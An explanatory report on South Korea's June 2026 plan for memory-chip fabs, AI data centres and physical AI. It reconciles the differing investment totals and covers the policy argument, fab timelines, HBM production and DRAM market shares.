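# South Korea's $880 billion AI and semiconductor investment plan of June 2026

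## What South Korea announced in June 2026

On 29 June 2026, President Lee Jae Myung announced the Three Mega Projects, a South Korean programme of investment in memory-chip factories, data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), and robots and other machines that AI controls. Private companies are to supply most of the money. The government puts the total at 1,558 trillion won (Theresia, 2026, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*, on the presidential office's website). At the exchange rate of late June, 1,000 trillion won was about $650 billion, so the total is about $1 trillion. The two largest items, chip factories in the southwest (800 trillion won) and a first phase of data centres (550 trillion), add up to about $880 billion. The chip factories alone would cost more than the government's annual budget of about 728 trillion won (Bae, 2026, *South Korea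 to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions*).

### Memory chips, gigawatts and the map

South Korea's position in AI depends on memory chips. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the chipmaking arm of the SK Group conglomerate, together make about two-thirds of the world's supply, according to Kim Tong-Hyung's 2026 Associated Press article, *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*. Their main product is DRAM, the fast working memory that a computer uses while it runs. They make it in fabs, factories that build circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. After the fab comes packaging, when manufacturers stack, connect and enclose the chips. AI data centres need large amounts of both ordinary DRAM and HBM, and by mid-2026 the worldwide rush to build these centres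 had brought both companies record profits.

The industry measures data centre capacity by how much power the centres can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. South Korea is starting from a low base. The internet company Naver plans to expand its AI data centre in Sejong to 55 megawatts and later to gigawatt scale, according to NVIDIA's *Seoul Purpose*. The national plan's 2035 target of 18.4 gigawatts equals more than 330 data centres of 55 megawatts each.

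Korean officials call the robotics part of the plan "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines such as humanoid robots, vehicles and factory equipment.

Most existing fabs are in the capital region, which consists of Seoul, Incheon and Gyeonggi Province. Samsung's main chip base is in Pyeongtaek, in southern Gyeonggi. Yongin is also in southern Gyeonggi, and Samsung and SK Hynix were each preparing or building a large new cluster there well before June. Chungcheong is south of the capital region. SK Hynix already makes chips there, in Cheongju, and the plan puts HBM and packaging plants in the region.

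The plan puts the four new memory fabs in the southwest, or Honam, which consists of the city of Gwangju and the two Jeolla provinces. Kim Tong-Hyung writes that the region lacks major industrial hubs, has long trailed the rest of the country, and has long been a political base for President Lee's Democratic Party. The plan assigns chip materials, components and equipment to the southeast, or Yeongnam, which includes Busan, Ulsan and Daegu and has much of the country's heavy manufacturing.

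### From a Facebook post to a national briefing

President Lee previewed the plan on 8 June at a press conference marking a year in office. In his *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung at the Press Conference* (2026), he promised to unveil "a large-scale investment project" soon, but gave no figures, and spoke of making the country "irreplaceable".

Two days later his policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, explained the reasoning in a Facebook post called "Project Trinity", which he published while in Italy with the president on a state visit. *Cheong Wa Dae policy chief pitches 'Project Trinity'* (Moon, 2026) covers the post at length. Cheong Wa Dae, or the Blue House, is the presidential office. Kim called semiconductors, data centres and physical AI the "industrial triangle of the AI era" and proposed that Korea combine them into one system.

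The president then sought the companies' support. He met SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, on 19 June and was due to meet Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, on 25 June, Yi (2026) reported in *President ramps up regional growth blueprint, putting AI, chips at center*. Chey had already set out his conditions in an interview with foreign media. Financial News (2026) quoted him on 18 June as saying that nobody can build a factory without power, land, people and water.

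At a forum of the Kwanhun Club, an association of senior journalists, Kim publicly called on 24 June for state investment "aggressive enough to transform South Korea's industrial map", in the translation of IANS's *S. Korea calls for aggressive investment in AI infrastructure*. He compared this investment to the motorway from Seoul to Busan, which began the country's industrialisation, and to the later broadband network. According to 문 (2026), in *김용범 "국가 부유해지는데 일부 국민, 성장서 멀어져"*, he argued that power grids, data centres and chip clusters now belonged in the same class, and that the room for them was in the provinces. He also confirmed that talks on a second chip cluster were nearly finished. The Korean press expected chip investments of 400 to 500 trillion won at the time, according to 임 (2026), in *靑정책실장 "반도체 클러스터 계획 마무리…수도권엔 더 못 지어"*.

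The actual figure for the southwest was 800 trillion won, and Kim seems to have expected people to doubt it. On 26 June he told a talk show that the first reaction would be "Is this real?" He denied that the government had "cooked up the numbers" and said the companies would explain why the figures were so large themselves. Sung (2026) reported the interview in *Kim Yong-beom, after meeting Kim Eo-jun*.

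President Lee presided over the briefing at Cheong Wa Dae on Monday 29 June. Lee Jae-yong spoke first of the two chairmen and named Gwangju as the candidate site for Samsung's next chip complex. Chey followed with SK's plans for chips and data centres, and ministers then set out what the state would provide. The president bowed to the two chairmen and called them national heroes, as Caixin Global's *South Korea Bets on Chips and AI in Sweeping Industrial Push* (2026) recounts. The plan had three parts, each with a headline target:

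- Semiconductors: four new memory fabs in the southwest, two from Samsung and two from SK Hynix.
- AI data centres: 18.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2035.
- Physical AI: first place in the world by 2030.

### Kim's argument, premise by premise

Kim's post and his Kwanhun Club speech fit together into one argument. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. A country that is good at only one of the three can be replaced. With chips alone it sells parts, with a power grid alone it rents out servers, and with factories alone it does contract manufacturing for others.
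2. Korea is one of the few countries that have chips, power infrastructure and advanced manufacturing at once.
3. The three strengthen each other, so a country that connects them is much harder to replace.
4. The AI boom is a lasting change in demand and not an ordinary upswing of the chip cycle.
5. The capital region has no land, power or water left for more fabs.
6. A fab takes seven to eight years to complete and Yongin will be full by about 2034 or 2035, so work on another site has to start now.

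Kim gave both the building time and the date for Yongin in NewsTomato's *'호남 반도체' 힘 실은 김용범…"용인도 예정대로"* (2026), where he warned that waiting for Yongin to fill would leave a gap of seven to eight years in chip supply. His building time may be optimistic, since Chey said at the briefing that SK Hynix had needed nine years to establish its cluster in Gyeonggi. A southwestern site that took as long would be ready in 2035 at the earliest, with no slack. The date when Yongin fills up is a forecast that depends on how fast the companies build there.

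The capital region still has room for chip investment, but Samsung's existing plans have already claimed it. On 29 June, President Lee said only that Yongin and Pyeongtaek were "already approaching their limits" in power and water, as Moon (2026) reported in *Lee vows to complete 'Korean-style AI industrial revolution' led by regions*. Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), a notice to investors from the same afternoon, set aside 1,650 trillion won for Yongin and the company's existing chip complexes up to 2040, about four times the 400 trillion won for Gwangju in the southwest. Policy adds to the physical limits, because the industry ministry's draft rules for the new Semiconductor Special Act reserved the status of supported chip cluster for places outside the capital region. The incoming governor of Gyeonggi objected through her transition team, as SBS Star's *Choo Mi-ae's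 Transition Committee* reports.

Korea plainly has two of the three strengths, the chips and the factories, but power is more doubtful. Kim counted power infrastructure among the country's assets on 10 June, yet on 26 June he said, "There is a monster called power chasing me", and feared that it would catch him. The grid may well be strong enough for Korea's current economy, but the plan would add a great deal to its load. *"반도체·AI에 발전량 58% 더 필요"…전문가들 "전력대책 시급"* (박, 2026) reports an estimate by Jeong Yong-hoon, a nuclear engineer at the science university KAIST, that the Yongin and southwestern clusters and the data centres would together need extra electricity equal to 58% of everything the country generated in 2025. Jeong presented the figure in July at a forum that an opposition lawmaker hosted against the plan. Even if his estimate is well off, Korea still has to build the power supply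 that the second premise counts as an existing strength.

The remaining premises are bets. One of them, that chips alone leave a country replaceable, is better read as a claim about the 2030s, because it looked wrong in mid-2026, when two firms with two-thirds of the world's memory output were earning record profits in a shortage. Ahn Hong-sang, an industry ministry official, said at the July forum that the United States and China were both expanding memory production aggressively. If they succeed, buyers will have other suppliers.

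Kim suggests how the three could strengthen each other. Data centres in Korea would let the country's chipmakers test new memory, packaging and inference chips (processors that run finished AI models) under real working conditions, and Korean factories would give robots somewhere to train at scale. He concedes that data centres employ few people once they are running, and expects the gain to come from the cooling, power-equipment, construction and maintenance firms that gather around them. This is plausible but has not been shown at anything like this scale. SK Hynix already supplies Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, so it learns from demanding customers without a data centre nearby. How much more it would learn from Korean data centres depends partly on whose chips they buy, which is presumably one reason the government wants them to give priority to Korean ones.

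Some parts of the plan depend on this premise more than others. The fabs would sell memory worldwide and could pay for themselves even if no Korean data centre opened. The data centres need either the spillovers that Kim describes or a large market for Korean computing. Chey is counting on that market. Bizhankook's *Government Provides Infrastructure, Samsung and SK Provide Investment* quotes him as saying he wants Korea to become a country that "exports intelligence".

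The plan depends on demand. At the Kwanhun Club, Kim asked whether the boom was an ordinary cycle or the start of a structural change, and argued that a structural change would call for a different response. Two days later he sounded more certain, and predicted that AI demand would grow faster than Korea could build fabs. Memory has a long history of booms that ended in gluts, and if a fab takes eight years to build, the market may well have changed by the time it opens.

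### Who pays and who builds

The companies are to pay for the plants, and Samsung and SK Hynix each pledged 400 trillion won for the southwestern fabs. SK, the energy and retail group GS, and Naver lead the spending on data centres.

The government is responsible for making the sites usable. At the briefing, the climate and energy minister took responsibility for electricity and water, and the land minister promised towns with housing and schools beside the plants. The government also promised a fast-track permit system to more than halve the time it takes to develop an industrial complex, which has been ten years or more. President Lee also promised tax incentives and said an official inside Cheong Wa Dae would manage the three projects directly for him. Gwangju and South Jeolla, which were merging into a single special city, indicated that they could contribute between 5 and 20 trillion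 won of the funding tied to the merger.

Part of the legal basis for the plan was already in progress. The Semiconductor Special Act, due to take effect on 11 August, gives designated clusters priority for electricity, water and roads. KIPEC's legislative digest *National Assembly Highlights (May 2026)* (2026) describes a data-centre bill under which national and local governments may support power, water and telecoms connections and the purchase of computing equipment.

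The state is also putting 30 trillion won into research on next-generation chips over 15 years, an average of 2 trillion won a year. SK alone expects to invest more than 100 trillion won a year in Korea over the next decade.

Under this division, the state has to build the power lines and water pipes first and cannot take them back afterward, while the companies can wait. In its notice, Samsung left the date of a board resolution blank and described the plan as "subject to change" with market conditions. SK Hynix will invest in the southwest in stages, depending on market demand and board approvals, according to Reuters' *Key facts on South Korea's three chip and AI 'mega projects'* (2026). Neither company gave a completion date for the southwestern fabs.

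It is also unclear whether the government or the companies chose the southwest. President Lee denied "twisting companies' arms" and said the companies made the investment decisions. Kim had argued at the Kwanhun Club that no firm would commit hundreds of trillions of won because a government pressed it to. Samsung attributed its interest in Gwangju to the support it expected there with electricity, water, workers and living conditions. By October the question had reached the National Assembly's annual audit of the government. *野 "호남 전력·물 턱없이 부족" 與 "남아돌아 수도권 송전"* (이, 2026) reports a complaint from a lawmaker named Yoon that the companies say the government decided, while the government says the companies did. Yoon wanted records of when the talks on the site began and whether anyone had considered a place outside Honam. The answer matters because Samsung and SK Hynix have more reason to stay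 through a delay, such as a late power line, if they picked the region on its merits than if they went along with the president's wish and could use the delay as an excuse to build elsewhere.

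## What the $880 billion counts

The $880 billion headline figure covers two items, the southwestern fabs and the first phase of data centres. Together they come to 1,350 trillion won, or $875 billion at the rate of 1,542.9 won to the dollar that Reuters used on 29 June. *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026) credits the 1,350 trillion won figure to Bloomberg and describes it as at least $880 billion over a decade for chips, data centres and robots. But the fabs and data centres account for the whole sum, so it does not include robots.

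The $880 billion also does not cover the full data-centre target that often appears next to it, which is 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. It includes 550 trillion won for a first phase of 8.4 gigawatts, less than half of that target. According to Bae, total data-centre spending would have to exceed 1,000 trillion won to reach the target. The fabs and the full data-centre programme would therefore cost at least 1,800 trillion won, or about $1.17 trillion.

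### From 1,350 to 1,558 trillion won

The government announced two more sums on 29 June, and they bring the total closer to the official one:

- Fabs and first-phase data centres: 800 + 550 = 1,350 trillion won.
- HBM and packaging plants in Chungcheong: + 81 = 1,431 trillion.
- State research on next-generation chips: + 30 = 1,461 trillion.

The accounting firm Samil PwC's *Q&A로 보는 ‘3대 메가프로젝트’* (2026) gives 1,461 trillion won as the sum of the government's announcements, 97 trillion less than the official 1,558 trillion.

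There is probably no missing item worth 97 trillion won, because the government seems to have added up its total by region. Theresia ties the 1,558 trillion to the transformation of three provincial regions. Lee (2026), in *대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트 브리핑*, a briefing from Pusan National University's semiconductor institute, lists what companies plan in each:

- Southwest, 896 trillion won: SK 470, Samsung 425 and the chip packager Amkor 1.
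- Chungcheong, 392 trillion: AI data centres 150, Samsung 140, SK Hynix 100 and the drugmaker Celltrion 2.
- Yeongnam (the southeast), 312 trillion: SK 140, Samsung 60, the defence and energy group Hanwha 55, Hyundai Motor Group 42, and about 15 from others.

Financial News' *수도권 GRDP 53% 집중…3대 메가, 지역균형발전 신호탄?* (2026) lists the same three regional totals. They add up to 1,600 trillion won, which exceeds the official total by 42 trillion, exactly the amount Hyundai pledged for Yeongnam. The official total therefore probably covers all three regions but excludes Hyundai's pledge.

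Judging by the arithmetic, the government's total of 1,558 trillion won appears to leave out Hyundai's Yeongnam plan. Hyundai presented the plan on 3 July, a few days after the government published the total, which would explain the omission. But Hanwha presented its plan at the same event, and the figures add up only if the total already includes Hanwha's 55 trillion won. The government may have had Hanwha's figure earlier.

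If the inference is right, the increase from 1,431 to 1,558 trillion won is the net result of two larger changes in opposite directions. The regional count leaves out about 190 trillion of the 550 trillion won for data centres. It includes roughly 360 trillion: the 150 trillion in Chungcheong, SK's 140 trillion in Yeongnam, and 70 trillion that SK plans in the southwest on top of its fabs. The rest must be for places outside the three regions, such as Donghae in Gangwon Province, where GS plans 2.4 gigawatts.

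The regional count also includes about 317 trillion won for projects other than the southwestern fabs, the Chungcheong HBM plants and the first-phase data centres. These include flash-memory production in Cheongju, displays in Asan, batteries in Ulsan and shipbuilding in Geoje. Hanwha's share includes 23 trillion won for space rockets, according to Financial News' *제조업 심장에 'AI·로봇' 심는다…영남·강원에 342조 초격차 투자* (2026). The official total also covers medicines, but it leaves out one of the plan's largest data centres.

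### Samsung's and SK's plans for the whole country

The largest totals come from adding up everything that Samsung and SK intend to spend in South Korea, including in the capital region.

Samsung told investors that its domestic investment would total about 2,450 trillion won from 2026 to 2040, including about 2,100 trillion for chips. The chip figure roughly matches the sum of 1,650 trillion for Yongin and the existing chip complexes, 400 trillion for Gwangju, and the 56 trillion that Reuters reports for HBM fabs in Cheonan and Onyang. The remaining 350 trillion or so is for consumer electronics, displays and other businesses.

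Samil PwC gives a higher figure for Samsung, 2,655 trillion won, with 2,030 trillion in the capital region and 625 trillion elsewhere. The most likely reason is that the notice covers Samsung Electronics, while the higher figure covers the whole Samsung group. Financial News' *호남 반도체 팹·영남 피지컬AI·충청 후공정…전국 첨단 밸류체인 시동* (2026) describes the 2,030 trillion won as a group plan that includes a biotechnology cluster in Incheon. The notice is the better source for Samsung's chip plans because the company issued it to investors and it gives a time period.

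Reports disagree more about SK, giving figures of about 1,000 trillion, 1,100 trillion or 2,100 trillion won. All three figures come from the company, but they measure different things. According to the statements that Reuters summarised on the day, SK Group had long-term plans worth about 1,100 trillion won for chips and about 1,000 trillion for data centres, or 2,100 trillion in total. The chip plans consist of 600 trillion for Yongin, 100 trillion for Cheongju and 400 trillion for the southwest. The Pusan briefing assigns the full 2,100 trillion to SK Hynix over ten years, but the data centres are largely the business of its sister company SK Telecom.

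Chey's promise of more than 100 trillion won a year for ten years comes to a little over 1,000 trillion, about half the group's total of 2,100 trillion. The difference may be partly because SK does not expect to pay for all its data centres. SK Telecom told investors it was considering money from partners, including global technology companies and overseas capital. Some of the spending may also come after the ten years. Chey's figure is the better guide to SK's own spending over the next decade, and the larger total is better read as the value of the projects SK hopes to lead.

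Samil PwC's figures for the two groups add up to 4,755 trillion won. Most of the very large numbers reported are this sum, rounded. The Pusan briefing gives about 4,800 trillion. *South Korea unveils massive tech projects* (Yang, 2026) reported nearly 5 quadrillion won, or $3.25 trillion, as the size of the plan itself. In July, President Lee similarly told business leaders of "about 4,700 trillion won in an AI megaproject" in his *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is three times the total on his office's website.

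More than half of the 4,755 trillion won (2,630 trillion) is for the capital region, which the official total leaves out. The remaining 2,125 trillion is still well above 1,558 trillion, mainly because SK's data-centre figure includes projects outside the three regions and the expansion planned up to 2035.

### Totals from before and after the announcement

Three more figures turn up often enough to cause confusion.

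The figure of 2,000 trillion won began as a forecast. Hours before the briefing, *Samsung, SK reportedly to invest $1.3 trillion over 10 years* (Kang and Kim, 2026) cited a Korea Economic Daily report that the two groups would announce up to 2,000 trillion won of investment over a decade. The newspaper expected each company to build four or five fabs around Gwangju, but they announced two each. On 4 July, Financial News still put the Three Mega Projects at more than 2,000 trillion won. Fabs, HBM plants, chip research and the full data-centre programme come to at least 1,911 trillion won, so the figure is defensible if it includes the second phase.

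The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, spoke about support for chip investment at a fiscal strategy meeting on 13 July. Financial News' *Top-Level Regulatory Exceptions for Semiconductor Mega-Zones* (2026) gives 957 trillion won as the private investment expected from all three projects. That total is too low if the data centres cost 550 trillion and the fabs 800 trillion. The figure probably covers only the companies' chip plans outside the capital region, which add up to the same amount: 800 trillion for the southwestern fabs, 56 trillion for Samsung's HBM fabs, 100 trillion for SK Hynix in Cheongju and 1 trillion for Amkor.

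In November, Wang (2026) put planned private investment at 1,600 trillion won in *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years*. That equals the sum of the three regional totals with Hyundai included, so the rise from 1,558 trillion does not necessarily mean that companies had promised anything new since early July.

| Trillion won | What it adds up | Source | Period | Region | Who pays |
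|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 957 | Chip plants (inferred) | Financial News, July | Not stated | Southwest and Chungcheong (inferred) | Companies |
| 1,350 | Southwestern fabs and first-phase data centres | Dina, June | A decade | Outside the capital region | Companies |
| 1,431 | The same, plus Chungcheong HBM plants | Sum of figures in Bae, June | No common period | Outside the capital region | Companies |
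| 1,461 | The same, plus chip research | Samil PwC, July | Ten years or more | Mostly outside the capital region | Companies; the state pays 30 |
| 1,558 | Official total | Theresia, June | Not stated | Southwest, Chungcheong, Yeongnam | Companies (inferred) |
| 1,600 | Official total plus Hyundai (inferred) | Wang, November | Not stated | The same three regions (inferred) | Companies |
| 2,000 | Forecast of Samsung's and SK's pledges | Kang and Kim, June | Ten years | Mainly the southwest and Chungcheong | Samsung and SK |
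| 4,755 | Samsung's and SK's plans for all businesses | Samil PwC, July | Samsung's to 2040; SK's "long-term" | Whole country | Samsung, SK and SK's partners |

For most purposes, 1,558 trillion won is the best figure because it is official and leaves out the capital region. For chips and AI computing alone, 1,431 trillion won is more suitable, since it excludes ships and medicines.

### New money, public money and firm money

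Samil PwC notes that both companies' totals include part of their existing investment plans and that the government's and companies' figures may overlap. The overlap with earlier plans is greatest in the capital region, where in January 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol's government already expected about 622 trillion won of chip investment, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon Unveils Government Support Plan to Foster Semiconductor Industry*. SK Hynix's plan for Yongin partly brings existing work forward, since the company now wants to finish its fourth fab there in 2033 instead of 2045.

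The official total seems to repeat fewer earlier pledges because it excludes the capital region, but it may still repeat some. Asia Business Daily's *Top 10 Conglomerates to Invest 270 Trillion Won in Regions* reports that ten conglomerates promised in February 2026 to invest 270 trillion won over five years outside the capital region, including in chip plants, batteries and AI. Nobody has published a list that would allow a proper comparison. But even if the 1,558 trillion won includes all 270 trillion, nearly 1,290 trillion would be newly pledged.

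Public money is a small part of any of these totals. If the regional reconstruction is right, the 1,558 trillion won includes no state money, and the 30 trillion for chip research is additional. In September the government's budget plan set aside 2.6 trillion won for a special chip account, 1.5 trillion for the southwestern cluster and 3.1 trillion for physical AI, according to Financial News (2026). These items total at most 7.2 trillion won, because the chip account may already include the 1.5 trillion. Companies would have to spend about 156 trillion won a year to reach 1,558 trillion in ten years. The state's actual share will be larger than in this comparison, because none of the totals appears to include the infrastructure that the state has to build.

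Little of the private money is firm so far. The southwestern fabs, which make up just over half of the official total, were still subject to demand and board approval when the companies announced them. SK's 140 trillion won for Yeongnam includes foreign capital that the group still has to attract. Samsung's projects in Chungcheong are further along. The Electronic Times' *중부 '착공', 서남 '부지'* (2026) reports that the company broke ground on three of them on 12 November, while the southwestern chip base was still in preparation and waiting on the relocation of Gwangju's military airport. Even if those three projects accounted for all of Samsung's planned spending in Chungcheong, they would amount to 140 trillion won, or 9% of the official total. One southwestern fab costs 200 trillion won on average, so a board vote to build one in full would commit more money than all of Samsung's Chungcheong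 plans.

### Won a year, share of GDP and dollars

The government did not state a period for the plan as a whole, so the yearly amount depends on the period assumed. The total of 1,558 trillion won is about 156 trillion a year over ten years, or about 104 trillion a year over the 15 years in Samsung's notice.

South Korea's GDP was about 2,560 trillion won in 2024, calculated from the capital region's output of 1,352 trillion won, which Financial News puts at 52.8% of the national total. The plan equals 61% of that year's GDP, or 6.1% a year if spread over ten years and 4.1% over fifteen. The 1,350 trillion won reported in headlines equals 53%. These shares are slightly too high for 2026, since the economy has grown since 2024. They are also a poor guide to how much the plan would add to GDP, because money that companies spend on imported machines and processors is not Korean output.

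The company-wide plans look much more demanding on the same measure. Samsung's 2,450 trillion won averages 163 trillion a year. With Chey's 100 trillion a year added, the two groups would invest about 10% of South Korea's 2024 GDP every year. Samsung's plan for Gwangju is worth more than seven times the city's annual output of 55 trillion won.

The average also doesn't show when the money would be spent. Bae puts the first 550 trillion won for data centres in the period up to 2029, while Reuters reports that construction is to begin by the first half of 2028. If both were true, most of the 550 trillion would be spent within about two years, at up to 275 trillion a year, or 11% of GDP, on data centres alone. The first phase will almost certainly take longer. Samil PwC describes 2029 as the year when the centres start to open in stages.

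Dollar figures also vary because sources use different exchange rates. On 29 June, Kim converted the 800 trillion won for the southwestern fabs to $518 billion, while The Korea Times (2026) converted it to $585 billion. Kim's figure implies about 1,544 won to the dollar, close to the Reuters rate. The newspaper's figure implies about 1,368, which was probably out of date.

The won seems to have strengthened by November. Wang equates 1,600 trillion won with about $1.2 trillion, which implies roughly 1,333 won to the dollar. Because the $1.2 trillion is rounded, the actual rate could be anywhere from 1,280 to 1,390. At 1,333, the $880 billion plan would be worth about $1.01 trillion and the official total would rise from $1.01 trillion to $1.17 trillion, even though the amounts in won stay the same. A stronger won does let the companies buy more imported chipmaking equipment and AI processors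 with the same budget.

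## The memory-chip factories Samsung and SK Hynix are to build

The four southwestern fabs will take longer to earn money than most other parts of the plan, so the case for them depends on global demand for memory chips in the 2030s.

### Why AI needs so much memory

A processor running an AI model has to fetch the model's numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, from memory repeatedly while it computes an answer. If they arrive too slowly, the processor sits idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, shortens the wait because thousands of connections carry data in parallel between the stack and the processor, usually a GPU (a chip that does many calculations at once). Long conversations also need more memory, since the system stores earlier results in a KV cache to avoid computing them twice. SK Hynix expects the cache to raise demand even for NAND, the slower flash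 memory that keeps data without power (Song, 2026, *SK hynix to Invest 54 Trillion Won in Yongin and Cheongju*).

In the third quarter of 2026, sales of DDR, the ordinary DRAM used in servers and PCs, were six times those of a year earlier, while HBM sales nearly doubled. AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, rely heavily on CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work with ordinary DRAM. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that cloud AI systems used to have four GPUs for every CPU and now have two. Each CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. It is easier to switch a fab between DDR and HBM than to use a packaging plant built for HBM for something else.

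### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM begins in the same kind of fab as ordinary DRAM, and most of what sets it apart happens afterward:

1. In the fab, machines build up memory circuits on a wafer layer by layer. They coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it with light and etch away the unwanted material, over and over for months.
2. The manufacturer etches narrow holes through the silicon and fills them with copper. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, will carry signals between the chips in a stack.
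3. It grinds the wafer thin, tests it and cuts it into chips.
4. The packaging plant stacks the chips, often eight or twelve of them, on a base chip and bonds each one to the chip below. Thermocompression bonding uses heat and pressure to join tiny bumps of solder. Hybrid bonding joins copper directly to copper, so the connections can sit closer together.
5. After a final test, the stack goes to the company that assembles the AI processor. For Nvidia that is TSMC of Taiwan, which mounts the GPU and the HBM side by side in one package.

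Samsung is developing hybrid bonding with connections no more than six micrometres apart, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 온양서 '패키징 승부수'…HBM·파운드리 동시 강화*. 박 also writes that bonding and heat control matter more as stacks get taller. One bad bond can waste every good chip in a stack, and taller stacks have more bonds. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 89% of stacks with twelve bonds come out right, compared with 85% of stacks with sixteen. At 98% per bond, the figures drop to 78% and 72%.

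A packaging plant must stack memory chips before they can be sold as HBM, and without enough packaging lines the finished wafers would go into storage. The companies therefore plan to expand packaging in Chungcheong in step with their fabs, as 권 (2026) reports in *초격차 반도체 생산능력 조기 확보*. HBM also takes more wafers and factory space than ordinary DRAM of the same capacity, SK Hynix explained in Song (2026), *SK hynix to Invest 1,100 Trillion Won*.

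The southwestern fabs would also be much farther from the Chungcheong plants than Yongin is. Access to the fabs was one factor in choosing a packaging site, according to Star News Korea (2026), and SK Hynix is putting its next packaging plant, P&T7, in Cheongju, where it already makes chips. The Pusan briefing lists advanced packaging among the plans for the southwest too, which would ease the problem.

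### From bare site to full output

SK Hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju shows how fast construction can go on a prepared site. SK Hynix planned to start building at the end of April 2024 and to spend 5.3 trillion won on the building and more than 20 trillion in the long run, including equipment. It opened the cleanroom, the dust-free hall where the machines stand, in October 2025, about 18 months later and ahead of schedule. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Invests 103 Trillion Won Over 5 Years* gives the third quarter of 2026 as the target for mass production, so installing and tuning the equipment takes most of another year.

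The company plans to build two bigger fabs next. Construction of Y2, its second fab in Yongin, is due to start in July 2027, with the first cleanroom opening in June 2029 and investment continuing until October 2031. Construction of M17, a NAND fab in Cheongju, is due to start in February 2027, with the first cleanroom opening in December 2028 and investment continuing until April 2031. According to Song, the first phase of the power and water works that Y2 needs is 99% complete, and M17 already has land, power and water.

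Building on a bare site first requires buying and leveling the land and bringing in electricity and water. Kim Yong-beom estimates that a fab takes seven to eight years, which would leave three to four years for this work. Counting from June 2026, the first southwestern fabs would be finished in 2033 or 2034. Wang reported that the government said in November it would get new fabs running at least two years ahead of schedule by speeding up permits and infrastructure. If it did so in the southwest, the date would move to 2031 or 2032, although neither company has published a schedule for its fabs there.

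### What the companies plan to build, and when

| Plant | Company | Product | Trillion won | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fabs in Gwangju | Samsung | Memory | 400 | None given |
| Two fabs in the southwest, exact site open in June | SK Hynix | Memory | 400 | None given |
| Onyang line 5 | Samsung | HBM packaging | 46 | Work began September 2026; opening June 2028 |
| Other Chungcheong chip plants, including Cheonan | Samsung | HBM and packaging | 14 | None given |
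| P&T7 and other packaging, Cheongju | SK Hynix | Packaging, including HBM | 20 | P&T7 brought forward in July 2026 |
| M17, Cheongju | SK Hynix | NAND | 80 (19.1 approved) | Start February 2027; first cleanroom December 2028 |
| M15X, Cheongju | SK Hynix | DRAM for HBM | More than 20 | Cleanroom October 2025; production target third quarter of 2026 |
| Y1, Yongin | SK Hynix | Memory | 31 approved | First cleanroom February 2027 |
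| Y2, Yongin | SK Hynix | DRAM, including HBM | 35.2 approved | Start July 2027; first cleanroom June 2029 |
| Third and fourth Yongin fabs | SK Hynix | Memory | Rest of 600 for all four | Construction complete by 2033 |
| First Yongin fab | Samsung | Chips | Part of 1,650 | Opening 2029 |

The June plan included 81 trillion won for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging in Chungcheong. Samsung's share was 56 trillion won, which had risen to 60 trillion by November. SK Hynix's 20 trillion won for packaging in Cheongju would account for most of the other 25 trillion in the June plan. *SK hynix speeds up Cheongju advanced packaging plant* (Financial News, 2026) reported in July that the company was moving up its spending on the plant, called P&T7.

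SK Hynix's board approved the 54.3 trillion won for Y2 and M17 on 7 August. It had approved Y1 earlier, and Argus' *S Korea's SK Hynix invests $15bn in semiconductor plant* (2026) puts the total for that six-cleanroom fab at 31 trillion won. The Asia Business Daily's *Yongin Cluster Investment to Expand to 600 Trillion Won* compares Y1 to six M15X lines. All of these fabs are on sites the company had before June. Neither SK Hynix nor Samsung has announced a comparable board decision for the southwest.

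SK Hynix's fourth and last fab in Yongin is now due in 2033 instead of 2045, which also moves the completion of its whole cluster there forward by 12 years. Reports disagree about what is being built "12 years earlier", but the figure does not apply to every fab in the cluster. Y1's first cleanroom has moved by only three months, from May to February 2027. The first fab in Samsung's own Yongin cluster is to open in 2029, only one to two years early, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026).

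The 2033 date is also only for construction. SK Hynix plans to install equipment gradually after that, so all four fabs will reach full output later.

The government also wants to double memory capacity within five years, by mid-2031. The Business Times' *South Korea unveils ambitious tech plan* (2026) describes this as a target for DRAM. According to Yi (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix pledge $519 bil. for southwestern chip hub*, the government plans to reach it by helping the companies build faster in Yongin and elsewhere in the capital region. Korea could therefore meet the target without opening any southwestern fabs, so meeting it would not be evidence that the southwestern project is on track.

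Doubling capacity in five years means growth of about 15% a year. The research firm Omdia, which Song cites, expects world demand for DRAM to grow by 19% a year through 2030, enough to multiply it by 2.4 in five years. The gap may be smaller if the government counts capacity in wafers. Each new generation of DRAM fits more memory onto a wafer, so output in gigabytes could more than double.

### Samsung against SK Hynix

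Samsung and SK Hynix have traded first place in DRAM. SK Hynix led narrowly in the third quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). Samsung retook the lead the next quarter, with 36% of revenue to SK Hynix's 32.1%, I-Connect007 reported, and has widened it since. The figures below for the three largest companies are from the research firm TrendForce, and the 2026 ones appear in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. The shares for CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, are from Counterpoint.

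| Company | DRAM share, Q3 2025 | DRAM share, Q3 2026 | DRAM sales, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 32.6% | 37.8% | $72.8 billion |
| SK Hynix | 33.2% | 28.7% | $55.3 billion |
| Micron (US) | 25.7% | 20.6% | $39.8 billion |
| CXMT (China) | 5% | 9% | 118.7 billion yuan (all sales) |

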